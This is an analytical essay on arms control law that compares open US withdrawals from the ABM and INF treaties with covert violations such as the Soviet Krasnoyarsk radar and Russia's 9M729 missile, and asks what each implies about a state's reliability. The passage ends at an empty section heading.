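# Lawful Treaty Withdrawal and Covert Violation as Evidence of a State's Reliability

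## What is the difference between leaving a treaty and secretly breaking it?

Most arms control treaties let a party leave. A government that no longer wants a treaty's limits can announce its withdrawal and wait for its obligations to end, or it can remain a member, claim to comply and build the forbidden weapon in secret. The United States has withdrawn openly from two such treaties, giving Russia six months' notice each time. It announced in December 2001 that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and in February 2019 that it was leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. While the INF Treaty was in force, Russia secretly developed the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile with a prohibited range. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, published in 2018 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence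 (ODNI), describes the method. Russia flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one, so that no single test showed a mobile missile of forbidden range. Russia denied any breach. A covert violation is a breach that a state conceals or denies while still claiming to observe the treaty. How much it should reduce trust in that state, compared with an open exit, matters to any government considering an AI agreement that its partners could leave.

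### What the two treaties limited

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, on the premise that limiting defences would help curb the race in offensive arms. It barred each side from defending its whole territory and allowed each only two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty also banned developing or testing sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based defences. These rules prohibited the national missile shield that President George W. Bush wanted in 2001.

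The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987) required both parties to destroy all their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres within three years, and banned them from producing or flight-testing such missiles again. It still allowed a party to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land if the party did not intend the missile for ground-based use, an exception that mattered later.

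Both treaties relied on "national technical means", the satellites and other instruments that each state operates for itself, to check compliance. They also prohibited concealment that impeded this checking. A party that hid a forbidden missile from the other side's satellites would therefore violate both the ban on the missile and the ban on concealment.

### How Article XV works

A withdrawal clause is a treaty article that lets a party leave lawfully, usually after a stated notice period. In both treaties it is Article XV, with almost identical wording. A party may withdraw "if it decides" that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other party six months' notice, including a statement of the events it "regards as" having jeopardized those interests. Lawyers call this a supreme-interests clause, and Koplow's *Russia,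 the CTBT, and International Law* describes such clauses as common in arms control.

The leaving state has to give reasons, but neither treaty sets up a body to decide whether they are good enough, so the state judges its own case. In its note of 13 December 2001, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction since 1972 and the long-range missiles that several states were developing. In *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, the law professor Daniel Joyner finds the stated reasons thin, arguing that the Americans cited a generally changed world and no specific extraordinary event. But Joyner quotes Bush's speech, and the diplomatic note is somewhat more concrete. It adds that some hostile groups had "recently" demonstrated their readiness to attack the United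 States, plainly a reference to September 11.

In 2019 the United States gave Russia's conduct under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as its reason for leaving. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced the withdrawal under Article XV and accused Russia of a "material breach", according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2019). In the Trump administration's *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), the president said that the withdrawal would go ahead unless Russia destroyed its offending missiles and launchers within six months.

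A notice period, the time between announcing a withdrawal and the withdrawal taking effect, leaves room for that sort of bargaining because the leaving state can still change its mind. It also gives the other party time to prepare. Helfer (2019) reports in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* that the political scientist Barbara Koremenos found longer notice periods more often in treaties with enforcement problems. This would make sense if negotiators value the warning most when a partner has the most to gain by breaking the treaty.

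### The general law of treaties

These clauses operate under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets general rules for agreements between states. Much of the convention restates custom that applies even to states outside it. It requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith and lists the permitted ways to leave it.

Article 54 allows a party to leave either as the treaty provides, as under Article XV, or with the consent of all the other parties. According to Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* (2012), a state that ignores the conditions of its withdrawal clause remains a party and may be in breach if it stops performing. Joyner, however, follows the Japanese scholar Masahiko Asada in treating a late or incomplete notice as a lesser wrong that does not undo the exit.

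Under Article 56, a state may leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause only if it can show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. It must also give at least twelve months' notice. Lawyers have disagreed from the start about which treaties imply such a right. According to Helfer, Humphrey Waldock, who prepared a draft of the rule for the UN's International Law Commission in 1963, put disarmament treaties among those that should continue indefinitely. When North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause, the UN Secretary-General rejected the attempt. The American exit from the ABM Treaty was lawful because both sides had negotiated a withdrawal clause, Article XV, in 1972. Without it, the American note of 2001 would have had a similarly weak legal basis.

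Under Article 60, a state may end a two-party treaty, or suspend it in whole or in part, if the other side commits a material breach. A material breach is either a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose or a repudiation of the treaty that the law does not permit. The 9M729 missile meets the first part of this definition if the American account is right, because the INF Treaty existed to abolish missiles of that range. A government that publicly renounces a treaty without any legal ground also commits a material breach, so openness alone does not make an exit lawful.

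Article 62 lets a state leave a treaty because circumstances have changed, but only under strict conditions, which *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty* (Kirgis, 2001) sets out. The change must be fundamental, unforeseen by the parties, and to circumstances that existed when they made the treaty. Those circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A state cannot use the article if it caused the change by breaching an obligation to another party. In May 2001 Kirgis thought that Bush was preparing such an argument. By August an American official, John Bolton, was pointing to Article XV instead. Article XV was attractive because it relies on a decision by the United States instead of the facts required by Article 62, which Russia could have contested.

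### Suspension

A state suspends a treaty when it stops performing it without formally leaving. Under the Vienna Convention, a lawful suspension releases the parties from performance only while it lasts, and they must avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. Withdrawal from a two-party treaty ends the obligations for good, and reviving them takes a new agreement.

On 2 February 2019, the United States suspended the INF Treaty and gave notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended it in response, and the treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Under Article XV alone, the United States would have had to observe the missile ban for another six months, but the suspension, justified by Russia's breach, ended American compliance at once.

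A state can also suspend a treaty without leaving it. In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and refused inspections while promising to respect the numerical limits. The treaty has no suspension clause, so Russia appealed to changed circumstances, citing Western support for Ukraine. Ryan (2024), in *Why Russia Is Treating Arms Control Treaties as Bargaining Chips*, rejects this argument because Russia's own invasion produced the change. Ryan suspects that Moscow preferred this "gray area" to withdrawal because it could still use an offer to resume the treaty as a bargaining chip. That motive is conjecture, but the legal point is strong. On Ryan's reading, the suspension was unlawful but open, so it was neither a lawful exit nor a covert violation.

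### Is a lawful exit simply compliance?

One can argue that the American exits give a partner no reason to doubt the United States' reliability, because the right to leave is part of the treaty, both sides agreed to it, and a state that uses it as written has kept its word. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, calls exit clauses a "lawful, public mechanism" for ending obligations and criticizes scholars who group exit with breach.

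Joyner argues that the verbs "decides" and "regards" in the withdrawal clause of the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) leave each judgement to the withdrawing state. The clause closely matches Article XV, except that it requires three months' notice to every party and to the UN Security Council. State practice supports Joyner's reading, since no government, including Russia's, disputed the validity of the reasons the United States gave in 2001 for withdrawing.

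Others have resisted the idea of an unlimited right to withdraw. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties*, a law-journal note, relies on the jurist Egon Schwelb, who accepted that each party interprets the clause for itself but insisted that the decision "must nevertheless be made in good faith". Joyner agrees, and takes good faith to mean sincerity and the absence of pretext. A government that invented a threat to escape a treaty would abuse the clause even if it gave notice on time.

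It is harder to settle whether anyone else can test that sincerity. In an exchange of comments published alongside Kirgis's analysis in 2001, Cédric van Assche argued that a court could determine objectively whether extraordinary events had occurred. André de Hoogh pointed to the precedent of North Korea's announced withdrawal from the NPT in 1993, when the United States, Britain and Russia questioned whether its reasons met the standard and the Security Council asked it to reconsider. David Sloss, who had taken part in the American deliberations at the time, replied that to the best of his recollection the pressure had been political and nobody had challenged North Korea's legal right to judge its own interests.

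Sloss's reading fits the text better. Article XV makes the right to withdraw depend on the party's decision, and van Assche's reading gives the words "if it decides" little effect. De Hoogh himself conceded that a court with jurisdiction over the United States would be hard to find. Good faith is still a legal limit on withdrawal, and other governments can look for evidence of pretext even if no court reviews the decision.

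The ABM case is an example of such evidence. Bush said in May 2001 that he wanted to leave the treaty's constraints behind, four months before the September 11 attacks, so the attacks he cited in December cannot have been his original reason. But the May speech and the December note both cited the danger of missiles in the hands of hostile states. That consistency counts against pretext, though it also suggests that "extraordinary events" had come to mean a policy disagreement that had existed for some time.

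Loose use of the withdrawal clause affects other treaties. Kirgis warned in December 2001 that if Russia acquiesced, the American grounds for withdrawal could become a precedent, and Joyner later argued that Iran could offer reasons at least as compelling for leaving the NPT. A state can also use the right to withdraw, which was designed for emergencies, as a threat. In September 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, a senior Iranian security official, said that Iran had not decided whether to leave and that the decision would depend on Washington's behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026).

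An honest exit under a withdrawal clause complies with the treaty, though Helfer points out that the departing state still answers for violations committed before its withdrawal took effect. Even so, a government that dismantled its own weapons because it expected the treaty to last loses that treaty whether or not the other side left lawfully. Helfer allows that exit can be read both as "the ultimate act of disrespect" for international rules and as a sign of respect for them, because the state announces its plans and accepts scrutiny.

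### Three questions about reliability

"Reliable" therefore covers more than one kind of conduct. It helps to ask separately whether a state keeps its obligations while bound by a treaty, whether it stays in the treaty, and whether it gives warning before it stops complying.

A state's compliance record is its history of keeping or breaking agreements while they apply to it. Its exit record is its history of leaving them openly. A state can have a good record on one and a bad record on the other. Russia remained a party to the INF Treaty during the years it worked on the 9M729 missile, so judged by withdrawals alone, it would have seemed a steadier partner than the United States. The reverse happened in 2001, when the United States announced its withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. It had the right to withdraw, but doing so still ended the treaty.

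Warning should be assessed separately because it depends on time as well as honesty. Six months' notice protects a partner only if its response time, the time it needs to match what the leaving state has started, is six months or less. The other parties get no warning of a covert violation until they discover it, and the detection lag, the time from the start of the violation to its discovery, can be years. Russia's suspension of New START shows why openness and lawfulness should also be assessed separately. The United States learned of the suspension from a public speech by President Vladimir Putin and had no notice period in which to prepare for the loss of inspections.

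## How did the United States leave the ABM Treaty, and how had Moscow broken it?

The Soviet Union secretly built a radar in Siberia that the ABM Treaty prohibited, which an American satellite found in 1983, and the United States openly left the treaty in 2002. Both cases involved the same rules and the same weapons, which makes them easier to compare. But the radar caused a dispute between Cold War enemies, while the withdrawal came when Bush and President Vladimir Putin were trying to make their countries partners. Some of the difference between the two reactions must come from that political change.

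### The talks of 2001

President Bill Clinton had tried to keep the treaty by amending it. According to Kile's *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control*, a chapter in the 2002 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Clinton's officials wanted Russia to accept a single site in Alaska with 100 interceptors, which they said needed only modest changes to the text. Russia refused. Bush took office in 2001 with larger plans, for defences on land, at sea and possibly in space that could hit a missile at any stage of its flight. His officials complained that the treaty restricted the tests they needed and that it belonged to a time when the two countries were enemies.

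Bush and Putin met in Slovenia in June and in Genoa in July, where they agreed to discuss missile defences together with cuts in offensive weapons. According to armscontrol.ru's *What was new on START Web site?*, Putin also warned in June that if the ABM Treaty ended, START I and START II, the 1991 and 1993 treaties on cutting long-range nuclear arms, would end too, and Russia would be free to put several warheads on each missile.

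Officials met between the summits but made no progress. According to Kile, the Russians complained that the Americans would not describe the system they planned to build and that their "new framework" offered little beyond a joint withdrawal from the treaty. Some in Washington suspected Moscow of stalling until budgets or public opinion ended the programme. In August John Bolton reportedly told the Russians that they had until November to agree. The White House denied that this was an ultimatum, but Bush said publicly that the United States would withdraw at a time that suited it.

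Both sides then gave a little ground. In September the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, said that Russia could accept changes that left the ban on a national missile defence intact. In October the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, reportedly postponed three tests that would have violated the treaty, so the administration was still complying with it while wanting to leave. The last attempt at a compromise, around the presidents' November meeting in Washington and Texas, failed over testing. Russia wanted to review the American test programme item by item, and the Americans feared that this would give Moscow a veto.

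Putin said afterwards that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty but that the Americans would discuss only a joint withdrawal. Boese reports in *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* that Rumsfeld admitted most of the year had been spent looking for a basis for both countries to withdraw together. The talks therefore gave Russia plenty of warning but little chance of changing the outcome.

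### The notice and Moscow's first reaction

Bush reportedly telephoned Putin on 7 December to tell him the announcement was coming. On 13 December the United States sent its note to Russia and to Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, the other former Soviet republics that had taken part in the treaty's work. In the text reprinted by the Arms Control Association, the United States listed threats, pointed out that the Soviet Union no longer existed and described relations with Russia as cooperative. It concluded that it had to build defences for its own territory, its forces abroad and its allies.

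Putin replied the same day in a statement that Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, circulated there with a *Letter dated 13 December 2001*. Putin accepted that the treaty gave each party the right to withdraw in exceptional circumstances. He called the decision "mistaken" but not unexpected. He said it did not threaten Russia's national security because Russia had long had the means to overcome missile defences. He defended his refusal to withdraw jointly and asked for a new legal framework, including a binding agreement to cut each side to between 1,500 and 2,200 warheads.

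Kile argues that Russia showed this restraint because its nuclear forces were shrinking for lack of money and it could do little to stop the American programme. Putin also wanted better relations with Washington to help the Russian economy, and a mild response might earn him the arms reduction treaty he was asking for. Others in Moscow were angrier. Alexei Arbatov, deputy chairman of the parliament's defence committee, warned that the exit would strengthen Russians who argued that nobody could trust the United States. According to Boese, Ivanov asked in Brussels why other countries should abide by agreements "if one country does not abide", which treated a lawful exit as a breach.

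The treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Two days earlier, 31 members of the House had sued Bush, arguing that a president cannot leave a treaty without Congress's consent, but the suit did not delay the withdrawal. On 15 June officials broke ground for missile silos at Fort Greely in Alaska. Boese (2002), in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty*, notes that the treaty would have allowed this site if the United States had built it strictly for testing. The more immediate gain was in testing, since the Pentagon planned to use a ship's radar to track a long-range target that August, which the treaty had prohibited. Ivanov called the American defences "virtual" and saw no need for an immediate response.

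### Were these extraordinary events?

Wanting to build missile defences cannot by itself count as an extraordinary event. Almost any government that leaves an arms treaty wants a weapon the treaty forbids, so if that were enough, the requirement would exclude almost no one.

The American case that the threat had changed was mixed. Worry about missiles from North Korea and Iraq was real and had support in both parties, and Congress had voted overwhelmingly in 1999 to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. But missile technology had been spreading for decades, and Putin told the *Financial Times* that neither terrorists nor "rogue states" had long-range missiles or were ever likely to have them. North Korea has since tested such missiles. The September 11 attackers had shown that hostile groups would kill on a large scale, but they used hijacked airliners, which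 a missile shield does not stop. Two Democratic senators, Carl Levin and Joseph Biden, pointed out that the American military chiefs ranked a long-range missile attack as the least likely threat to the country.

The end of the Soviet Union is an even weaker reason. It had happened ten years earlier, and in 1997 the United States had signed a memorandum with four of the successor states to continue the treaty, though the Senate never approved it.

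The treaty also probably didn't block any defence the United States could have built soon. Senator Jack Reed said in June 2002 that the technologies that would have violated it were still "mere concepts". Biden told reporters that the threats did not meet the treaty's standard for withdrawal, but he doubted that the legal argument would have any practical effect.

Biden was probably right on both counts. If "extraordinary" has its usual meaning, it does not cover a slow and familiar change in the threat. But the decision was Washington's to make. Russia called the reasons "unconvincing", but in practice Article XV gave it little more protection than a clause allowing either side to leave for any reason on six months' notice.

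### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

Article VI of the ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar there can detect incoming missiles, but one deep inside the country can also track warheads towards their targets and direct interceptors at them, which specialists call battle management. Because large radars take years to build, a forbidden one would be an early sign that one side was preparing a national missile defence.

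The Soviet Union built such a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. An American newspaper article, *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, put it about 600 miles inside Soviet borders. The antenna faced north-east across Soviet territory, so both the radar's location and its orientation broke the treaty.

In *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), Michael Krepon explains why Moscow built the radar at Krasnoyarsk, drawing on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savel'yev and Nikolay Detinov. The Soviet military wanted to watch the north-eastern approaches for American missiles. A site near the Arctic city of Norilsk would have been lawful, but it had brutal weather and no infrastructure for construction, and Krasnoyarsk was cheaper. Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk, and the government prepared a cover story that the radar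 would track objects in space.

Many in Washington believed the radar was for battle management. Twenty senators wrote to President Ronald Reagan in 1988 that its inland position gave up at least six minutes of warning, which would be an odd choice for an early-warning radar. The Soviet insiders had an interest in the more innocent explanation, but the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* reported in 1985 that an American official had also remarked on the savings. The official said a lawful site would have cost only somewhat more and concluded that the treaty had "low priority" in Moscow. Even if the radar was only for early warning, a leadership that broke a central rule to save on construction was not taking the treaty very seriously.

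The satellite found the radar in July 1983, after the Soviet Union had been building it for several years. Cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed the discovery, even though the building rose ten storeys above the forest and American satellites could then see objects a few inches across.

Soviet officials kept to the cover story for most of the decade, even though some knew it was false. In a December 1986 note published by the National Security Archive, the official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI because its antenna faced inward. He added that the Americans disputed the many explanations about space they had heard. In July 1988, a Soviet negotiator still said the radar was designed to track "space objects", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*.

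Moscow also accused the United States of violating the treaty with new radars in Greenland and Britain. The accusation had some basis in the text, which confined new early-warning radars to national territory, but the United States replied that it was modernizing existing radars. In November 1987 six senior Soviet officials sent the leadership a paper that the archive has published as *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They proposed that, as a last resort to prevent an American withdrawal, the Soviet Union could dismantle the equipment at its own prohibited radar if both countries promised not to use their right to withdraw for ten years.

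One of the six was the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. On 23 October 1989 he told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty and that the leadership had known this for some time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He said it had taken the leadership four years to "sort out matters with this station". The Soviet Union had already promised to dismantle the radar unconditionally, and work began in May 1990.

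### What each act cost the other side

Russia had much more warning than the United States did. Bush spoke publicly of moving beyond the treaty on 1 May 2001, more than thirteen months before it ended, and the Pentagon did not plan to finish the Alaskan silos until September 2004. Russia therefore had more than three years to respond before the first interceptors were due. The Soviet Union gave no warning of the radar, but it was so large and slow to build that the satellite found it about four years before American analysts expected it to work. A smaller violation, or one quicker to complete, could have stayed hidden until it was ready for use.

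Neither act did much immediate military harm to the other side. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the American arms control agency, said in 1985 that Soviet violations had not yet damaged American security. In July 1988 Colin Powell, then Reagan's national security adviser, sent him a secret *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* on whether to call the radar a material breach. Most of Reagan's advisers thought the radar met the definition, because its construction had already reduced the warning time the rule was meant to protect. Yet no agency wanted to suspend any part of the treaty or had a military response to propose. Some warned that declaring a material breach and then doing nothing would look weak.

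The American exit did not disarm Russia either. In 2018 the Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears* described the long-range defences the United States had built since leaving as too limited to be effective against Russia's arsenal. Russia worried that, in the future, American nuclear and conventional weapons might destroy most of its missiles on the ground and better defences might then intercept the rest.

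The violation delayed diplomacy for longer than the withdrawal did. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the U.S. government announced that it could not sign any agreement on long-range nuclear arms or on defensive and space weapons while the radar stood. It had not made every arms agreement depend on the radar, since Reagan had signed the INF Treaty the previous December. But Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted cuts in long-range arms, and he had to give up the radar first. After Shevardnadze's speech, The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* noted that the radar had also helped Reagan justify the American missile defence programme that Moscow most wanted to stop.

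In one respect, the American withdrawal did more harm than the Soviet violation. The Soviet Union could correct its violation because the treaty was still in force and the United States could withhold something Gorbachev wanted. The treaty then lasted another twelve years. When the United States withdrew, Russia had no violation to demand that it correct, and the limits on national missile defences ended permanently.

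### START II and the Moscow Treaty

On 14 June 2002, the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II. START II would have limited each side to 3,500 deployed long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles with several independently targeted warheads. The first President Bush had called such missiles the most destabilizing strategic weapons, because a few of them can destroy many of an enemy's missiles and they are also tempting targets.

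START II was already close to dead before the United States left the ABM Treaty. Boese (2002), in *Russia Declares Itself No Longer Bound by START II*, calls Russia's announcement "more symbolic than substantive". When Russia ratified START II in May 2000, it made the treaty's entry into force depend on American approval of several 1997 agreements, some of which clarified the ABM Treaty, and the United States never approved them. Many Russian politicians also disliked START II because it would have forced Russia to replace its multiple-warhead missiles with expensive new ones. They had come to value it mainly as leverage for preserving the ABM Treaty. The American withdrawal ended that leverage and gave Russia a respectable reason to drop a treaty it had never much wanted.

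On 24 May 2002, during the notice period, Bush and Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or Moscow Treaty, which committed each side to no more than 2,200 deployed warheads by the end of 2012. Bush had at first doubted that the cuts needed a binding text, but Russia insisted on one. Agreeing to it was a real concession to Russia, which had just lost the ABM Treaty, but Russia got little else. According to Woolf (2003), in *Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia had wanted the detailed counting and elimination rules of the START treaties and a statement that American defences would not undermine its forces. The treaty contains neither.

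The Moscow Treaty was also easier to leave. *U.S., Russia Sign Treaty Cutting Deployed Nuclear Forces* (Bleek, 2002) reports that it ran to fewer than 500 words, included no verification, and let either party withdraw on three months' notice without citing extraordinary events. American negotiators had also wanted a right to exceed the limits on 45 days' notice. Arms control between the two countries continued after the United States left the ABM Treaty. START I remained in force until 2009 despite Putin's warning, and the two countries signed New START in 2010.

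### Putin's claim of 2018

On 1 March 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons to the Russian parliament and said that Russia was creating them in response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and the missile defences that followed. They included a heavy missile called Sarmat, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-powered underwater drone and a glider called Avangard. A missile carries Avangard to the edge of space, and the glider then steers towards its target at more than twenty times the speed of sound. Putin said that nobody had listened to Russia's earlier objections and that they should listen now.

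Avangard's history is the best documented, and it does not fit the claim well. Avangard descends from a Soviet weapon system called Albatross. The Soviet government ordered Albatross in February 1987, with a gliding warhead meant to manoeuvre around American defences, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2016). The analyst Pavel Podvig's site, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2015), lists flights of an early glider in February and March 1990 and another flight on 27 June 2001, almost six months before Bush gave notice. Putin's assertion that the new weapons were not left over from the Soviet Union is therefore misleading in Avangard's case.

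Podvig's list includes a 2001 test of the glider, before the United States left the treaty. That undercuts a later Carnegie Endowment for International Peace article, which sides with Putin and says history "appears to back him up" because Russia first tested the glider in about 2004, two years after the exit. The mistake is understandable, since Russia publicized the February 2004 test but did not announce the one in 2001.

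The Soviet Union began the glider specifically to defeat American missile defences, while Reagan was promoting them and fifteen years before the United States left the ABM Treaty. The prospect of those defences therefore seems to have produced the weapon. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, goes too far in the other direction when it denies that American missile defences have started arms races or that American restraint has ever stopped a build-up.

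The exit may still have affected how much Russia spent on the glider. The Moscow Times (2020) dates serious new investment to 2004, after the American withdrawal, though it also considers the weapon of little importance to the nuclear balance. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says work resumed in the mid-1990s, while Podvig uses the contracts to date the current project's formal start to around 2009. The exit, and the American interceptors it allowed, probably strengthened the case in Moscow for funding a weapon that already existed in early form. The evidence does not show that Russia would have abandoned the glider if the treaty had survived.

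The other weapons are harder to judge. Sarmat replaces a Soviet missile that was wearing out, so Russia would have needed something like it anyway. The cruise missile and the drone could be responses to American defences, since neither follows the high arc of the missiles those defences are built to intercept, but the main evidence for that motive is Putin's word. He spoke less than three weeks before a presidential election, and Brookings' *Putin on the nukes* argues that he was mainly addressing Russian voters.

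Putin's account of the US withdrawal changed over time. In 2001 he said that it did not threaten Russia, but TASS's *US withdrawal from ABM Treaty created threat of disrupting balance of forces* reports that in December 2014 he said it threatened both Russia and the global balance of forces. In his 2018 speech he recalled how poor and weak Russia had been after the Soviet collapse and said that the Americans had seen no point in considering its opinion. This is consistent with Kile's 2002 explanation of Putin's restraint, and it makes his calm response in 2001 poor evidence that Russia had accepted the loss of the treaty.

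## How did Russia develop the 9M729 missile while the INF Treaty was in force?

A satellite photograph was enough to show that the Krasnoyarsk radar was in the wrong place, but the 9M729 violation was much harder to detect. The 9M729 is a cruise missile, a small pilotless jet with a warhead, about seven metres long and launched from a truck. Russia was building similar missiles that the INF Treaty allowed, and no photograph could show how far this one could fly.

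### How two kinds of test produced a banned missile

The INF Treaty banned only land-based missiles, so Russia could build cruise missiles of any range for its ships and aircraft and test them on land. According to the Congressional Research Service, a source in the Russian defence ministry told the press in 2014 that firing a naval missile from the ground saved money and made data easier to collect. The treaty required these tests to use a fixed launcher that served no other purpose and looked different from the launchers of ground-based missiles.

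According to ODNI, Russia exploited this rule by first flying the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flying it shorter distances from a mobile launcher. An observer could take the long flights for lawful tests of a naval missile and the short ones for lawful tests of a short-range army missile. From the two sets of flights, Russian engineers learned that the missile could fly the longer distance and that it worked from a truck. Novator, the bureau that designed the 9M729, was developing permitted cruise missiles at the same time, which Russia tested at the same site. American intelligence thinks Russia expected those tests to conceal the 9M729's development.

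If this account is right, both the long and the short flights were illegal. The exception for fixed launchers did not cover a missile meant for use on land. Keeping the mobile flights short did not make them legal, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out. Once one missile met the definition, the ban applied to every missile of that type. The American case therefore depends on one factual claim, that Russia fired the same missile from both launchers.

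### From the first flight to deployment

American intelligence thinks the secret programme had probably begun by the mid-2000s. Russia started flight tests in 2008 at Kapustin Yar, a test range in the south-west of the country, and had finished them by 2015. The United States noticed the tests in 2008 but did not recognize a violation. Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress in 2015 that Russia could have been developing a lawful missile for ships or aircraft, and that only later tests revealed a ground-launched one.

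The Obama administration mentioned its concerns to Congress in late 2011. It first raised them with Russia in May 2013 and told its NATO allies in January 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service. In July 2014 it publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty, and President Barack Obama wrote to Putin about the finding.

Some Republicans suspected that Obama's officials had hidden the problem so that the Senate would approve New START in 2010. Christopher Ford, a former Senate aide who later handled arms control on President Donald Trump's National Security Council, knew that suspicion well, but he writes in *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts* (2025) that people who worked on the intelligence deny it and say the analysis simply took time. The way Russia arranged the tests makes this believable, since little distinguished the missile from a naval one until Russia fired it from a mobile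 launcher. This explains the next delay less well, since the administration briefed Congress in late 2011 and then waited about a year and a half to confront Russia.

The United States therefore detected the missile about three years after its first flight and perhaps six years after development began, but still some five years before Russia deployed it in December 2016. CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)* reports that Russia had two battalions by February 2017, each with four launchers. One battalion was still at Kapustin Yar, and Russia had moved the other to an operational base. By December 2018 Russia had made fewer than 100 of the missiles. As at Krasnoyarsk, the United States discovered the system before it was ready for use, but this time Russia finished it.

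For more than four years after the first American complaint, Russia denied having any such missile. It also asked for more information, and ODNI interprets these requests as an attempt to learn how the United States had found out. Ford revealed the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, in a public speech in Washington on 29 November 2017. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, then acknowledged the missile existed but said its range was too short to violate the treaty.

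This change of story damages Russia's credibility, but Victor Esin, a former chief of staff of Russia's strategic missile force, offers an innocent explanation. Esin (2019) says in *A Russian View of the U.S. INF Withdrawal* that Russia did not know which missile the Americans meant, because Washington refused to name it for fear of exposing a source. Once Russia knew, he says, it supplied the dates and distances of the tests.

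Russia could very likely identify the missile. By early 2017 the United States had given Moscow the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies that made the missile and launcher, and the coordinates of the tests. Very few programmes could have matched all these details. The two governments contradict each other about the test records. ODNI said in November 2018 that Russia still refused to answer questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher.

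### Russia's case for a 480-kilometre range

Ryabkov said in November 2018 that Russia had fired the missile to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres. On 23 January 2019 the Russian defence ministry displayed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign military attachés and journalists near Moscow.

Esin gives the fullest version of the Russian argument. In Esin's account, the 9M729 is an upgrade of the 9M728, an army missile that the United States did not call a violation. Both have the same diameter, engines and amount of fuel. The newer missile has a more powerful warhead and a better guidance system, which make it heavier and add 53 centimetres to the launch tube. Its range is therefore 480 kilometres instead of 490. Soldiers could not add fuel, because the factory filled the missiles and delivered them in tubes that prevented refuelling.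 The longer tube did not fit the old launcher, so Russia built a new one that carries four missiles instead of two.

The United States and its main allies stayed away from the display, which American officials dismissed as a public relations event. Their absence made it easier for Russia to say that they did not want an answer. But Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary of state for arms control, pointed out that inspecting the missile would not show how far it could fly. Test flights chosen by Russia would not have proved Russia's claim about its range either, since a government can always bring a missile down early, though one confirmed long flight would have refuted it.

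Missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann checked the claim another way in The Insider's *With neighbors like these* (2025), by estimating the missile's range from its size. He used dimensions based on Russia's own statements, a length of 6.73 metres and a diameter of 51.3 centimetres. A missile of that size has room for about 433 litres of fuel, or 407 kilograms. Hoffmann assumed that it uses the engine of the Kalibr, a related family of naval missiles. That engine would burn about 188 kilograms an hour at a cruising speed of 800 kilometres an hour, so the fuel would last 2.16 hours and carry the missile about 1,728 kilometres.

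On the same assumptions, a missile with a range of 480 kilometres would carry only about 113 kilograms of fuel, little more than a quarter of what would fit. Hoffmann had to estimate the type of fuel, the size of the tank and the engine's consumption, but the missile would comply with the treaty only if the estimated range were more than three times too high.

A weakness of the calculation is that it would also give the 9M728 an illegal range, as Hoffmann accepts, because that missile is only about half a metre shorter than the 9M729. Perhaps both missiles could fly much further than Russia admitted, or perhaps the method overstates the space for fuel. The calculation shows that Russia could easily have given the 9M729 a forbidden range, but not how much fuel Russia actually put in.

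### Doubts while the data were secret

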